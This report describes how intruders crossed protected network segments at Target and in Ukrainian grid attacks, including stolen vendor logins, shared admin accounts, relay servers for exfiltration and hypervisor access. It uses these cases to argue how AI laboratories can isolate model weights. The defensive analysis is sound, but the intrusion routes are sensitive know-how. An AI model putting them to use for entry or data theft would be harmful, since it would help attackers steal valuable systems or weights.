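# How intruders reached protected network segments, and what this implies for isolating AI model weights

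## Protected network segments and the connections into them

Network segmentation means dividing an organisation's computer network into parts and controlling what passes between them. Companies use it to keep their most valuable systems, such as payment records or industrial controls, apart from the computers staff use for email and browsing the web. Five intrusions between 2013 and 2021 defeated that separation or cast doubt on it: at the American retailer Target, at electricity companies in Ukraine, at the shipping group Maersk, at the software maker SolarWinds and its customers, and at the fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline. This separation now also matters to artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories. The core of a trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A laboratory that wants to isolate the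 weights has to do so while its other networks stay connected to the internet.

*Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a segment as a part of an organisation's network that is divided from the rest, either with separate hardware or in software. A segment usually groups related machines and acts as a small network. A protected segment holds the organisation's most valuable systems, and its designers intend people and programs to reach it only through a few controlled connections.

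### A small office network

An accounting firm with forty employees might have its laptops, printers and payroll server on one network. Dragos' *Enhancing ICS Security with OT Network Segmentation*, a guide from a company that secures industrial plants, calls this a "flat network" if the devices can communicate with each other without restriction. If a salesman on such a network opens a malicious attachment and intruders gain control of his laptop, they can connect from it directly to the payroll server. They can try passwords saved on the laptop or look for an unpatched flaw, and repeat this from each additional machine they compromise. Security staff call moving from one compromised machine or account to others lateral movement, and segmentation exists largely to limit it.

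Suppose the firm gives the payroll server its own segment and puts a firewall in front of it. A firewall is a device or program that checks each attempted connection against a list of rules and allows or blocks it. CISA's *Layering Network Security Through Segmentation* (2022) explains that the rules can refer to a network address, an application or a port (a numbered channel on which a program listens). The firm writes one rule that lets two laptops in the accounts department reach the payroll program on one port, and the firewall blocks everything else. The salesman's laptop can no longer reach the server, so the intruder has to take over one of the two accounts laptops first or find another connection that the rules permit. A crossing is the move from the ordinary network into the protected segment.

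That is a real gain, though smaller than it may seem. The firewall checks where a connection comes from and which program it is for. It cannot detect who is operating the accounts laptop, so an intruder who has taken it over can cross without breaking any rule. CISA therefore advises organisations to work out how an adversary could bypass a boundary, so that they can at least watch the routes they cannot close. Weak boundaries also seem to be common. CISA wrote in 2022 that boundary protection had been the most frequent finding in its network architecture assessments since 2015, across several industries.

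### The connections that a segment keeps

To keep payroll running, the firm needs someone to repair the server, update its software and get salary payments to the bank, so it soon adds more firewall rules to allow this work. In a larger organisation, a protected segment usually keeps connections for administrators, vendors, the identity system, monitoring tools, software updates, and incoming and outgoing data. An intruder can try to use any of these connections.

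Administrators log in to configure and repair machines, using accounts that can change almost anything. This access makes it far easier for intruders to reach their goals, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Secure administration* (2025). A common defence is the jump host, a monitored machine that all administrators must go through to enter the segment. The firewall then accepts administrative connections only from that machine. In Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations*, the administrator opens a remote desktop session to a dedicated server set up similarly to a locked-down workstation. The same page warns against running a secure workstation as a virtual machine inside an everyday computer, because an intruder in the everyday computer could compromise both. A jump host that administrators reach from ordinary laptops seems to have a related weakness, since whoever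 controls the laptop can watch the session and type into it.

The Australian Signals Directorate also asks for separate administrative accounts and for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, accepts text messages or phone apps as the second proof at the lowest of its five security levels. From the next level up, it calls for physical security keys for any sensitive interaction with the weights, with a fresh check either every time or after a short period such as 60 seconds. The short period matters because multi-factor authentication protects the act of logging in and does much less against an intruder who is already on a machine and waits until its owner has logged in.

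Vendors, the outside companies that maintain equipment or software, mostly want to work remotely. They usually connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel across the internet that puts a distant computer on the internal network as if it were plugged in at the office. Employees who work from home use VPNs too. The tunnel protects against eavesdropping but not against malicious software on the remote computer, and a company has limited control over its vendors' laptops. RAND asks laboratories to review the security of every new vendor, which helps but gives a laboratory much less control than managing the vendor's machines itself.

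An identity system is the set of servers that decide who may log in to what. Many companies use Microsoft's Active Directory, in which servers called domain controllers store and enforce the accounts and permissions. Running one identity system for the whole company, including the protected segment, is convenient. But if the payroll server relies on the office's domain controller to check logins, whoever controls the domain controller can create an account that the payroll server will accept, and the firewall cannot distinguish this from any other login. A company can therefore separate its networks well and still have almost no separation between its accounts. There is also a reasonable argument for sharing an identity system. RAND recommends single sign-on even at its lowest security level because fewer ways of logging in leave fewer ways to attack, although one system then guards everything.

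Monitoring tools raise a similar problem. Security and maintenance teams install programs on machines in every segment that report faults and suspicious activity to a central server. Many of these tools can also change settings or run commands on those machines, so an intruder may gain more from the central server than from most of the machines it monitors. CISA notes that the management network is often especially trusted and ideally has its own strict controls and monitoring.

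Software updates are harder to refuse than any of these. Old flaws are among the easiest ways into a machine, and RAND's second level allows seven days to install a security update on staff devices and 21 days on production systems. But each update brings someone else's code into the segment with permission. Organisations often receive updates in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a small segment between the internal network and less trusted ones. *Network Separation and the Demilitarized Zone*, from the industrial heating equipment maker Watlow, lists update servers among the systems usually placed in a DMZ, along with VPN servers, login servers and servers that pass on plant data. Staff can inspect incoming updates in the DMZ, but this cannot help much if the software maker itself has signed and shipped a tampered update.

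The remaining connections carry ordinary data. The payroll server takes in hours worked and sends out payment files. A power company copies readings out of its control network, which operates physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves, so that office staff can plan and bill. Intruders can attack through inbound data or use an outbound channel to steal whatever the segment was supposed to protect.

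Dragos says that each of these connections needs the same protection as the more trusted of the two zones it joins. Under this rule, the accounting firm would have to guard the vendor's access, the domain controller and the update server as carefully as the payroll server, which would make the protected segment much larger than the network diagram shows.

### What makes model weights different

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model performs well on enormous amounts of data. They contain the result of everything the developer spent on data, computing power and research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, meaning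 its layout before training. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, a skilled intruder can copy model weights and leave without altering the file, and the owner may never find out. An owner who does find out has few options, because stolen weights can't be cancelled like a card number or reset like a password. They keep working on any suitable hardware, and the thief can make more copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) adds that a thief can remove the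 developer's safety training.

A laboratory can gather its model weights on a limited number of servers, which favours the defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the research ideas behind a model, which are in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. A protected segment is therefore a sensible way to secure weights, provided that the people and programs that need them can still do their work.

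*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of work that require direct access to the weights. Training produces them. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose. Interpretability research studies how a model works internally to produce its outputs.

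In all four, the machines need the weights, but most of the people involved do not need to be able to read or copy them. A chat service can pass text in and out. Researchers who fine-tune a model could, in RAND's proposal, work through a narrow interface that accepts inputs and returns results. Interpretability research seems harder to restrict in this way, because researchers may want to run their own code directly on the weights, and RAND sketches separate arrangements for such work. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless a laboratory cuts that number to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

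Model weights also need protection in more than one place. RAND considers five environments: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, public service over the internet, and installations run by another organisation. Each may have its own copy of the weights and its own connections, and the public service has to stay online.

### Weight enclaves and RAND's five security levels

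A weight enclave, a term used in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is a protected segment containing the machines that hold or use unencrypted model weights. How strong its boundary has to be depends on the attacker, so RAND matches five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with five classes of attacker, whose definitions Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. SL1 should stop amateurs, up to roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000. SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, on the scale of one capable person with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 covers criminal syndicates, comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and insiders, such as a senior researcher who has far less money and skill but already has access. SL4 is meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state agencies, with 100 people,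 a year and $10 million; the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, with 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a personal estimate that may well be out of date. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's SL2 rules out.

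### Five cases of different kinds

The intruders in the five cases had different aims, and only some are confirmed to have entered a protected segment. In the table, "build system" means the machines that turn source code into the software a company signs and releases.

| Case | Year | Asset | Aim | Confirmed crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2013 | Payment-card data from shop tills | Theft | Yes |
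| Ukrainian grid companies | 2015 and 2016 | Control networks that operate breakers | Disruption | Yes |
| Maersk | 2017 | Windows computers across the company | Disruption | Disputed how much internal boundary there was to cross |
| SolarWinds and its customers | 2020 | SolarWinds' build system, then customers' email and other data | Spying | Yes |
| Colonial Pipeline | 2021 | Business computers; the pipeline's control network was the feared target | Extortion | No crossing into the control network confirmed |

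These five cases are not all clearly failures of segmentation. Colonial itself stopped its pipeline, and nobody has confirmed that the intruders reached the network that controls it. NotPetya, a destructive program, hit Maersk and many other organisations, costing them more than $10 billion in total by an estimate that RAND cites. How far Maersk had divided its internal network is disputed, so its case may show more about what happens on a nearly flat network than about how a boundary fails.

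To cause disruption in Ukraine or at Maersk, attackers only had to get commands or code into the segment. A weight thief also has to get a file out, and that file may be terabytes in size. Target and SolarWinds are closer comparisons because the intruders took data, but card numbers and emails are small next to the weights of a leading model. The five cases are therefore much better evidence about how intruders get into a segment than about whether they could have taken weights out of it.

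## Vendor access and administration accounts: Target, 2013

Intruders stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target in late 2013, after entering its network with a refrigeration contractor's login. Mulligan (2014), Target's chief financial officer, told the Senate in written answers that the breach also affected partial personal data on up to 70 million customers. The card details came from the tills, which were in the part of the network that handles payments, so the intruders must have crossed into that part from wherever the contractor's login led. Nobody has publicly shown how they did this.

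The main official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and outside analyses while Target was still examining the breach. Much of that reporting came from unnamed people close to the investigation. More evidence about segmentation appeared later, in an internal test report that became public in 2015 and in Target's 2017 settlement with most US states.

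### From a contractor's login to the tills

The intrusion began at Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and air-conditioning company in Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania. People close to the investigation told KrebsOnSecurity (2014), the reporter Brian Krebs's news site, that thieves had used an infected email to steal Fazio's login for Target's systems. They stole it at least two months before the card theft started, so probably by late September. Investigators said Fazio's main protection was the free version of a malware scanner, which runs only when someone starts a scan. In an email included in SC Magazine's *Hackers accessed Target systems using stolen vendor credentials*, Target confirmed that the intruder had stolen a vendor's credentials and used them to get in.

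In a statement that KrebsOnSecurity (2014) printed in full, Fazio said that it did not monitor or control Target's cooling equipment remotely, and that it used its connection only for electronic billing, contract submission and project management. Fazio probably needed only a password to log in. A person who had managed Target's vendors told KrebsOnSecurity that the retailer rarely asked vendors for a second proof of identity, and then only if they needed direct access to confidential information.

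The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November, according to a timeline by the Senate Commerce Committee's staff, who took the date from the *New York Times*. KrebsOnSecurity's sources gave the date as 15 November. They also said that between 15 and 28 November the intruders installed card-stealing software on a small number of tills and checked that it worked. By 30 November it was on most of Target's tills.

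Jarvis and Milletary (2014) analyzed this software for the security company Dell SecureWorks in *Inside a Targeted Point-of-Sale Data Breach*. To process a payment, a till has to briefly hold the contents of the card's magnetic stripe unencrypted in its memory. The software searched for the payment program by name, read through its memory in ten-megabyte pieces, and saved anything that looked like stripe data to a file whose name resembled that of a Windows component.

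The tills had no direct path to the internet, so the intruders used Target's own servers as a relay. Every seven hours, their software on each till checked the time and, if it was between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., moved its file to a collection server inside the network. Another server, which could reach both the collection server and the internet, fetched the accumulated data about once an hour and sent it out by FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. Some versions of the sending program also sent data only during the day, apparently to hide the transfers among other traffic.

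The intruders installed the program that sent out the stolen data on 30 November and updated it twice around midnight between 2 and 3 December. They began moving data out on 2 December. Over the next two weeks they collected 11 gigabytes through a server in Russia, according to an analysis by the security company Seculert cited by Senate Commerce Committee staff. People close to the case told KrebsOnSecurity that much of the data had gone to several hacked computers, including one at a business in Miami and one in Brazil.

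Target's officials testified that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December. By 15 December the company had removed most of the malware and thought it had removed all of it. On 18 December it found 25 more infected tills (Gordon, 2014, *Target taking actions on security, executive says*, Associated Press).

### How the intruders may have crossed

It is fairly clear how the intruders got into Target's network and what they reached, but not how they moved from one to the other. Target and the states agree that the intruders used a vendor's login, and the 2017 settlement describes unauthorised access to the systems that process card payments and to those that store customers' contact details. Jarvis and Milletary conclude that the intruders controlled an administrator account on the tills, based on where the software was stored and the fact that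 it had installed itself as a system service. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff write that it is unclear how the intruders got from the billing system to the tills, and Jarvis and Milletary call the intruders' movement through the network "largely unknown".

Even the intruders' starting point is uncertain. The sources from early 2014 describe a web portal for billing, while KrebsOnSecurity (2015) refers to a VPN login that Fazio's technicians used. According to Supermarket News' *Target settles with states over data breach*, the states found that the intruders had reached a "gateway server". These may all be parts of one arrangement, but they imply different amounts of work for an intruder. A portal login opens a single application, which the intruder must then break out of to reach the server it runs on. An intruder with a VPN login can skip that step, unless the company restricts what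 vendors can reach through the VPN.

A former member of Target's security team offered KrebsOnSecurity an openly speculative explanation of the crossing. Target's administrators maintained the billing system, called Ariba, from inside the company, probably with the same Active Directory accounts they used for almost all internal applications. The server behind the portal would then have had some connection to the rest of the corporate network, and an intruder who controlled that server might have captured an administrator's login and used it elsewhere. Avivah Litan, a fraud analyst at the research company Gartner, thought that an intruder who gained higher Active Directory privileges this way might have bridged the segmentation.

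Another explanation is that the intruders used an account that came with server-monitoring software. KrebsOnSecurity (2014) noticed that an account name in the malware, Best1_user, matched one that comes with BMC Software's monitoring program, Performance Assurance. The name is unusual enough that a coincidence seems unlikely. Jarvis and Milletary made the same connection and suggested that the intruders might have taken over the account to move through the network.

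The code shows only that the malware used the account to log in to the collection server and leave stolen data there for pickup. The intruders already controlled the tills by then, so this doesn't show that they used the account to get in. BMC replied that it had not generated the password in the malware and that nothing suggested a flaw in its products. KrebsOnSecurity pointed out that the intruders could still have misused an account installed by BMC's software. They also disguised their sending program with the name of another BMC product, BladeLogic, so they may have chosen the account name as a disguise too.

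The US Department of Homeland Security linked a list of tools to the malware, including PsExec and a component of System Center Orchestrator, both legitimate Microsoft products that can install and run programs on machines across a network. Jarvis and Milletary thought these tools might indicate how the malware reached the tills. The malware spread from a few tills to most of them in about two days, which is consistent with the use of such tools, but someone with a simple script and an administrator's password could have spread it about as fast.

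None of these explanations is proven, and more than one could be true. In each, the intruders take over an administrator's login, a service account or a software distribution tool that already had authority on both sides of the boundary. They would not have had to defeat any effective firewall in front of the tills.

### Verizon's tests and the settlement with the states

Target's network may have had no internal barrier that would keep an intruder from the tills. Days after the breach became public, Target hired security consultants from Verizon to attack its network from the inside, partly because it expected lawsuits from banks. They worked from 21 December 2013 to 1 March 2014, and KrebsOnSecurity obtained their confidential report and published its main findings in 2015. The consultants found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including tills and servers in the stores.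 They could communicate with tills directly from the core of the network. In one test they took over a deli scale in one store and used it to reach the checkout tills in another.

The consultants also found many ways to gain the privileges they needed. Several servers held a file of valid network logins. Some database servers had weak administrator passwords, and some web servers still had the default ones. The consultants used these weaknesses to gain domain administrator access, which gave them control over all the machines and users in a Windows domain. Within a week they had cracked 472,308 of 547,470 passwords, or 86 percent.

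The consultants' findings are the strongest public evidence on Target's segmentation, but Target would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were genuine. The tests found routes that were open to an intruder, but they began after the theft and so don't show which route the thieves took. The network was probably at least as open in November, because the tests started less than a week after Target had removed most of the malware, and a company in such a crisis is more likely to tighten its internal controls than to loosen them.

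The findings also help explain the relay. Jarvis and Milletary inferred from the malware that the tills were cut off from the internet, and Verizon found them open to the rest of the company. Target therefore seems to have had a boundary between its tills and the outside world, but little or none between its tills and its other computers. Any internal machine with internet access could then connect the two.

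Verizon's consultants also attacked Target from the internet between 3 and 14 February 2014. They found some flaws but could not get into any of the systems they tested. Target had fixed many problems by then, so the results are not directly comparable with those of the internal tests. But a company that had commissioned only the external test would have received a reassuring report, even though a deli scale on its network could connect to the tills.

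In a May 2017 settlement, Target agreed to pay $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia. *Target and States Resolve 2013 Data Breach Investigation with $18.5M Settlement* (2017), by the law firm Balch & Bingham, adds that the intruders had gained access to a customer service database. This may explain the theft of contact details, which the Senate staff could not account for. The settlement text, the State Attorneys General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, contains no findings about how the intruders crossed between network segments. It gives only indirect evidence on segmentation, through what the states wanted Target to do.

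Target had to separate its card systems from the rest of its network, and to scan and map the connections between the two to find paths to the card systems. It also had to set up a penetration testing programme, in which hired attackers look for ways in. Other clauses covered vendor and service accounts, including two-factor logins for vendors and administrators. Target also had to restrict or disable unnecessary network programs that gave access to the card systems, or to any other component whose compromise would endanger them. This clause would cover a management tool running on an office server. The duties to map and separate the network ended after five years, but the list of expiring duties does not include penetration testing.

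The states required Target to segment its network and also asked it to find out what actually crossed the boundary, which suggests that they were not satisfied with a boundary on a network diagram. The requirement does not prove that Target had no segmentation before.

### Why certification did not show isolation

In September 2013, about two months before the intrusion, Target obtained certification under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies require merchants to meet before processing card payments. Target later told investors that an independent assessor had found that the part of its network that handles card data complied with the standard. An assessor could have issued the certificate without establishing that the tills were isolated, so it need not contradict Verizon's findings.

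Litan told KrebsOnSecurity that the standard in force at the time did not require merchants to keep payment systems on a separate network. A commenter using the name Anton Chuvakin objected in the comments that it more or less did, because a company that did not segment its network had to bring all of it up to the standard, so most chose to segment. If this is right, segmentation served partly to reduce what an assessor had to examine. The company drew a line around its card systems, and the assessor looked mainly at what was inside. But the isolation of the tills also depended on machines outside the line, such as the server behind the billing portal.

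The standard required a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system that Fazio logged in to was not technically part of Target's payment systems, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's staff. In Target's defence, Litan told KrebsOnSecurity that a company which believed its network was properly segmented would not have needed two-factor logins for everyone. If Target reasoned this way, its confidence in the internal boundary led it to accept a weaker login at the edge of the network.

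An assessment can also confirm that a control exists without showing that it works. KrebsOnSecurity quotes Verizon's consultants as finding that Target had a password policy that staff were not following. Target also had a comprehensive program for scanning its machines for flaws, but it fixed those flaws late or not at all.

It is also possible that the assessor made mistakes, or that the network changed after September. The standard required merchants to change or remove default accounts, and Verizon found default passwords in use. The published findings do not show whether the machines with those passwords were in the part of the network that the assessor had examined. If they were, Target was not compliant; otherwise, it may have been compliant and still exposed, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a certificate. One reader of KrebsOnSecurity noted that version 3.0 of the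 standard, published in November 2013, required penetration tests to check that segmentation worked.

### The unanswered alerts

Target also had tools that detected part of the attack. A malware detection system from the security company FireEye raised urgent alerts each time the intruders installed a version of their sending program, according to a *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation cited by the Senate Commerce Committee's staff. Symantec's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. Target's security team did not react, and it had not allowed the FireEye system to delete suspicious programs automatically. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", may help explain the team's inaction, since staff who receive many false alarms could have mistaken it for another one.

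The first FireEye alerts came on 30 November, two days before any data left. A prompt response could have prevented most or all of the loss, but by then the card-stealing software had been on some tills for up to two weeks and was on most of them. None of the reported alerts concerned the intruders' move from the office network to the tills. If Verizon's description is accurate, a connection from an office machine to a till would have broken no rule and would have been unlikely to trigger an alarm.

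Target could also have limited the damage after the theft began, because its tills took in new card details every day. Stopping the transfer after a week would still have protected the next week's customers. A laboratory might not have that chance, because a finished model's weights already exist in full and a response comes too late once a complete copy has left. An alert about an unexpected outbound transfer from a weight enclave should therefore stop the transfer automatically, and a person can then decide whether to resume it. False alarms would interrupt real work, but this should be tolerable if the enclave has only a few approved destinations, since a transfer to any other destination would be suspicious. The Senate staff suggested a similar list of approved FTP servers for Target. Jarvis and Milletary did not know whether Target had filtered its outbound traffic strictly and the intruders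 had found a server with permission to use FTP.

### What this requires of a weight enclave

The case supports a rule that no vendor account or general-purpose management tool should be able to reach both sides of an enclave's boundary. It also suggests that a laboratory should treat an enclave as isolated only after people have seriously tried to cross into it and failed.

How well the rules would have worked at Target depends on the intruders' route, which is unknown. If they used BMC's service account or Microsoft's distribution tools, the rule about access would have blocked them. If the internal network was open, a test would have exposed it, as Verizon's did within weeks. If they captured a Target administrator's login, the rule about access would not have been enough, because that account belonged to an employee, so a laboratory would also need separate administrator accounts for the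 enclave.

The access rule is stricter than RAND's advice to review the security of each new vendor. A review would probably have found Fazio's weak malware protection, but the former vendor manager doubted that Target had ever done even a basic assessment of such companies. That would be understandable, since a contractor that submits invoices looks harmless. Fazio mattered because of what its login could eventually lead to, which a review of the contractor alone would not have revealed.

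AI laboratories have contractors much like Fazio. Their data centres need cooling, and the companies that service the pumps and chillers may want remote access to temperatures and fault messages. An expert at another large retailer told KrebsOnSecurity that vendors commonly get such access for updates and troubleshooting, and that it saves the retailer from hiring or training more staff. Laboratories have the same incentive. A laboratory could put the cooling controls on a separate network with no route to the machines that hold weights, and copy temperature readings out of the enclave without letting any data back in. The cooling company should submit its invoices through a portal whose server has no connection to the cooling controls or the machines that hold weights.

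Hardware maintenance is harder to keep out. Processors and memory fail regularly in a large cluster, and the manufacturer's engineers may want to diagnose faults remotely. Servers usually contain a small management computer that can restart the machine or replace its built-in software, even when the main system is off. A manufacturer's account that works both on those computers and on ordinary servers elsewhere in the company would break the rule. The laboratory's own staff could instead run the diagnostics inside the enclave and send the results to the manufacturer, or let an engineer in under supervision with an account that exists only there. Repairs would take longer, leaving expensive machines idle.

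The closest counterpart to the management software at Target is probably a contractor's monitoring software. A laboratory may pay an outside company to collect logs and performance data through a small program on every server. If that program accepts commands and runs both in the enclave and on office machines, the contractor's central server is a path across the boundary. The enclave needs its own copy of the monitoring system, with separate accounts and no commands from outside. Running two copies takes more work, and staff may neglect the enclave's because it is smaller. That would still be a problem, but an intruder would have to get into the enclave before exploiting the neglected server.

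The rule is hard to apply when a laboratory rents its computers from a cloud company. That company is itself a vendor, and the laboratory cannot keep it out because the company's administrators and tools control the machines on which the enclave runs. The laboratory can demand that the company apply the same separation to its own staff and manage the enclave's machines with accounts and tools used for nothing else. Checking that the company has done so is much harder than checking one's own network.

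Tests should start where an intruder would plausibly start. A laboratory could give its testers a contractor's ordinary login, an infected office laptop or control of a cooling sensor, and ask them to reach a machine that holds weights. Verizon's deli scale shows why tests should include devices that people rarely think of as computers. The testers should also be free to attack the management tools and the accounts of the people who run them, since a test limited to the firewall would miss every route suggested for Target. The laboratory needs to repeat the test whenever it adds a vendor or a tool, because one new connection can invalidate the earlier result.

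## Remote operator access: the Ukrainian grid attacks

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, using the companies' own control software. Their route into the control networks is much better understood than the one used at Target. They logged in through a VPN with employees' passwords, and the firewalls apparently treated them as employees.

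Most of the public evidence comes from two American accounts published in 2016. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, is based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The visiting team could not examine the technical evidence. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, produced *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* with specialists from SANS, a security training organisation. SANS staff had seen some of the forensic data but had no recordings of network traffic during the attack. In a 2021 update to CISA's public version of the ICS-CERT alert, the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

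### From an emailed document to the control network

From March 2015, people at the companies received emails with Word or Excel files attached. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that the subject line was "Mobilization", which must have looked plausible in a country at war. Anyone who opened the attachment saw a prompt to enable macros, which are small programs stored in a document. If they agreed, the macro installed BlackEnergy 3, a program that let the intruders communicate with the infected computer and collect information from it.

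ICS-CERT was less certain about BlackEnergy's role. It had reports of the malware on several systems but no definite link to the blackout, and it pointed out that any similar remote-access program would have worked.

E-ISAC thinks that the intruders had access for more than six months before they cut the power. They stole passwords, apparently by recording keystrokes, and used them to take over more of the office systems. They did this by hand, unlike NotPetya, the program that hit Maersk in 2017, which used stolen logins to spread automatically. In one case, according to ICS-CERT, the intruders created their own domain accounts and then gave them privileges. Anyone monitoring new accounts could have noticed this weeks before the attack. E-ISAC also thinks it likely that the intruders soon moved away from the machines they had first infected and worked as ordinary authorised users, in which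 case cleaning those machines would have removed the malware but not the intruders' access.

From the office networks, the intruders could find the VPN connections into the control networks. These connections seem to have required only a username and password. E-ISAC writes that they "appear to lack" a second factor, while Sobczak and Behr state as fact that they lacked one.

Accounts differ on how well the companies had separated the two networks. A *Wired* article that Low (2016) reposted describes the control networks as well segmented, with robust firewalls, and more secure than some in the United States. Robert Lipovsky, a researcher at the security company ESET, told Sobczak and Behr that it should not have been so easy to get from business computers to the workstations that ran the grid. Both descriptions may be accurate, because even a good firewall that blocks everything except the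 VPN does little to stop someone who has a VPN login.

### Opening the breakers

The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other, around 3:30 p.m. Breakers are switches that can disconnect a power line, and dispatchers normally open and close them from a screen in a control room.

ICS-CERT describes two methods the intruders used to cut power. They opened most of the breakers by taking over dispatchers' workstations with remote-access tools that the companies had installed. The dispatchers' keyboards and mice stopped responding, and they watched the intruders move the cursor and shut down substations. In other cases, the intruders ran a correctly configured copy of the control program on a remote computer and sent commands through the VPN directly to the server that managed the grid. A rule that only certain workstations may send commands could have stopped the second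 method, but not the first.

Each of the three companies used a different control system, so the intruders had to learn each system. According to E-ISAC, the intruders did not exploit a flaw in any of them.

The number of substations affected is uncertain. E-ISAC gives at least 27 but considers this probably too low. Its summary lists 30 for one company, Kyivoblenergo, and ICS-CERT says the intruders operated breakers at more than 50. The outage lasted three hours at Kyivoblenergo and less than six in most places. E-ISAC rates the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

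The intruders tried to prolong the outage. They changed passwords and wiped computers with a program called KillDisk. They also corrupted the built-in software of the converters that passed commands to substations, so dispatchers could not close the breakers remotely even from a working computer. At one company they set the backup power supply of the main data centre to switch off a few hours later. The companies restored power quickly because their staff were used to operating the grid by hand, which they then had to do for months.

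### Why a list of approved programs would not have kept the power on

Exploit code uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers did not intend. E-ISAC observed none in this attack, because the intruders could get what they wanted from functions that worked as designed. The macro ran because an employee allowed it. The VPN accepted a valid password, the remote-access tools let a logged-in user control a workstation, and the control software opened breakers on command. Installing security updates faster would therefore have made little difference. The intruders may still have used an exploit that nobody found, since they deleted logs and nobody knows exactly how they corrupted the converters. But those converters accept software updates from authorised users over the network, so a stolen password would have been enough to corrupt them.

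A common defence against malware is to let a computer run only programs on an approved list. ICS-CERT says that such a list would have blocked BlackEnergy and KillDisk from running, and E-ISAC says that it would have had a limited role on the office computers and would not have prevented the attack on the grid.

They describe different stages of the attack. A list of approved programs is practical on dispatchers' workstations, which change little, and blocking KillDisk there would have made recovery easier. The power would still have gone out, because any usable list would have included the control program and probably the remote-access tools. The companies' list also could not have restricted what ran on the intruders' own computer. A list on the office machines might have stopped the intrusion at the start, but it is harder to maintain there, and the intruders could have stolen a password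 another way.

### Malware that sent commands itself, 2016

On 17 December 2016, another attack caused an outage at one high-voltage substation of Ukrenergo, Ukraine's transmission company. In June 2017, ESET and Dragos published analyses of malware that could send commands to breakers in the protocols used by substation equipment, without using a dispatcher's screen. The malware had two activation dates written into it, one of them 17 December.

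It was not certain that this malware caused the outage. Dragos said it had confirmed the link, and ESET thought it highly probable. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated it only "possibly true", because Ukrenergo had not said it found the malware on its systems. One of its three authors worked with Dragos and took no part in the rating.

E-ISAC did not establish where in the network the malware ran. The possible locations it considered were a computer in the control centre, one on the communications network between the control centre and its substations, and one inside the substation. The malware contained the address of an internal server through which it could send traffic out. Researchers assumed this address was specific to the target, which would mean the intruders already knew the network when they configured the malware.

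E-ISAC also pointed out that an intruder in any of these positions could probably have opened the breakers with the company's own tools. The malware therefore did not remove the need for access to the control network. But malware that sends commands directly to the equipment can bypass restrictions in the control program, such as one that stops a dispatcher from opening breakers outside his region.

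Nine months earlier, E-ISAC had predicted something like this in its report on the 2015 attack. It expected intruders who met limits in the operator's software to try to inject commands directly, and recommended that equipment check whether a command comes from an authorised machine.

### Entry through the hypervisor, 2022

The third attack caused an outage on 10 October 2022, during the full-scale war. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) describe the security company Mandiant's investigation in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*. They attribute the attack to Sandworm, a group they link to Russian military intelligence.

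Sandworm was inside the organisation's network by June 2022. Mandiant could not determine how it got in, but the first trace was a hidden control page on an internet-facing server. The group then reached the control network through a hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. One of those virtual computers ran MicroSCADA, software for monitoring and controlling substations. Sandworm may have had access to it for up to three months.

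Control of the hypervisor let the intruders attach a disc image to the virtual computer, like putting a CD into a drive. The system was set to run discs automatically, so a script on the disc started a utility that came with MicroSCADA and gave it a file of commands. Mandiant could not recover the commands, but they were probably meant to open breakers. The maker no longer supported the installed version of MicroSCADA, which accepted such commands by default, unlike versions released since 2014.

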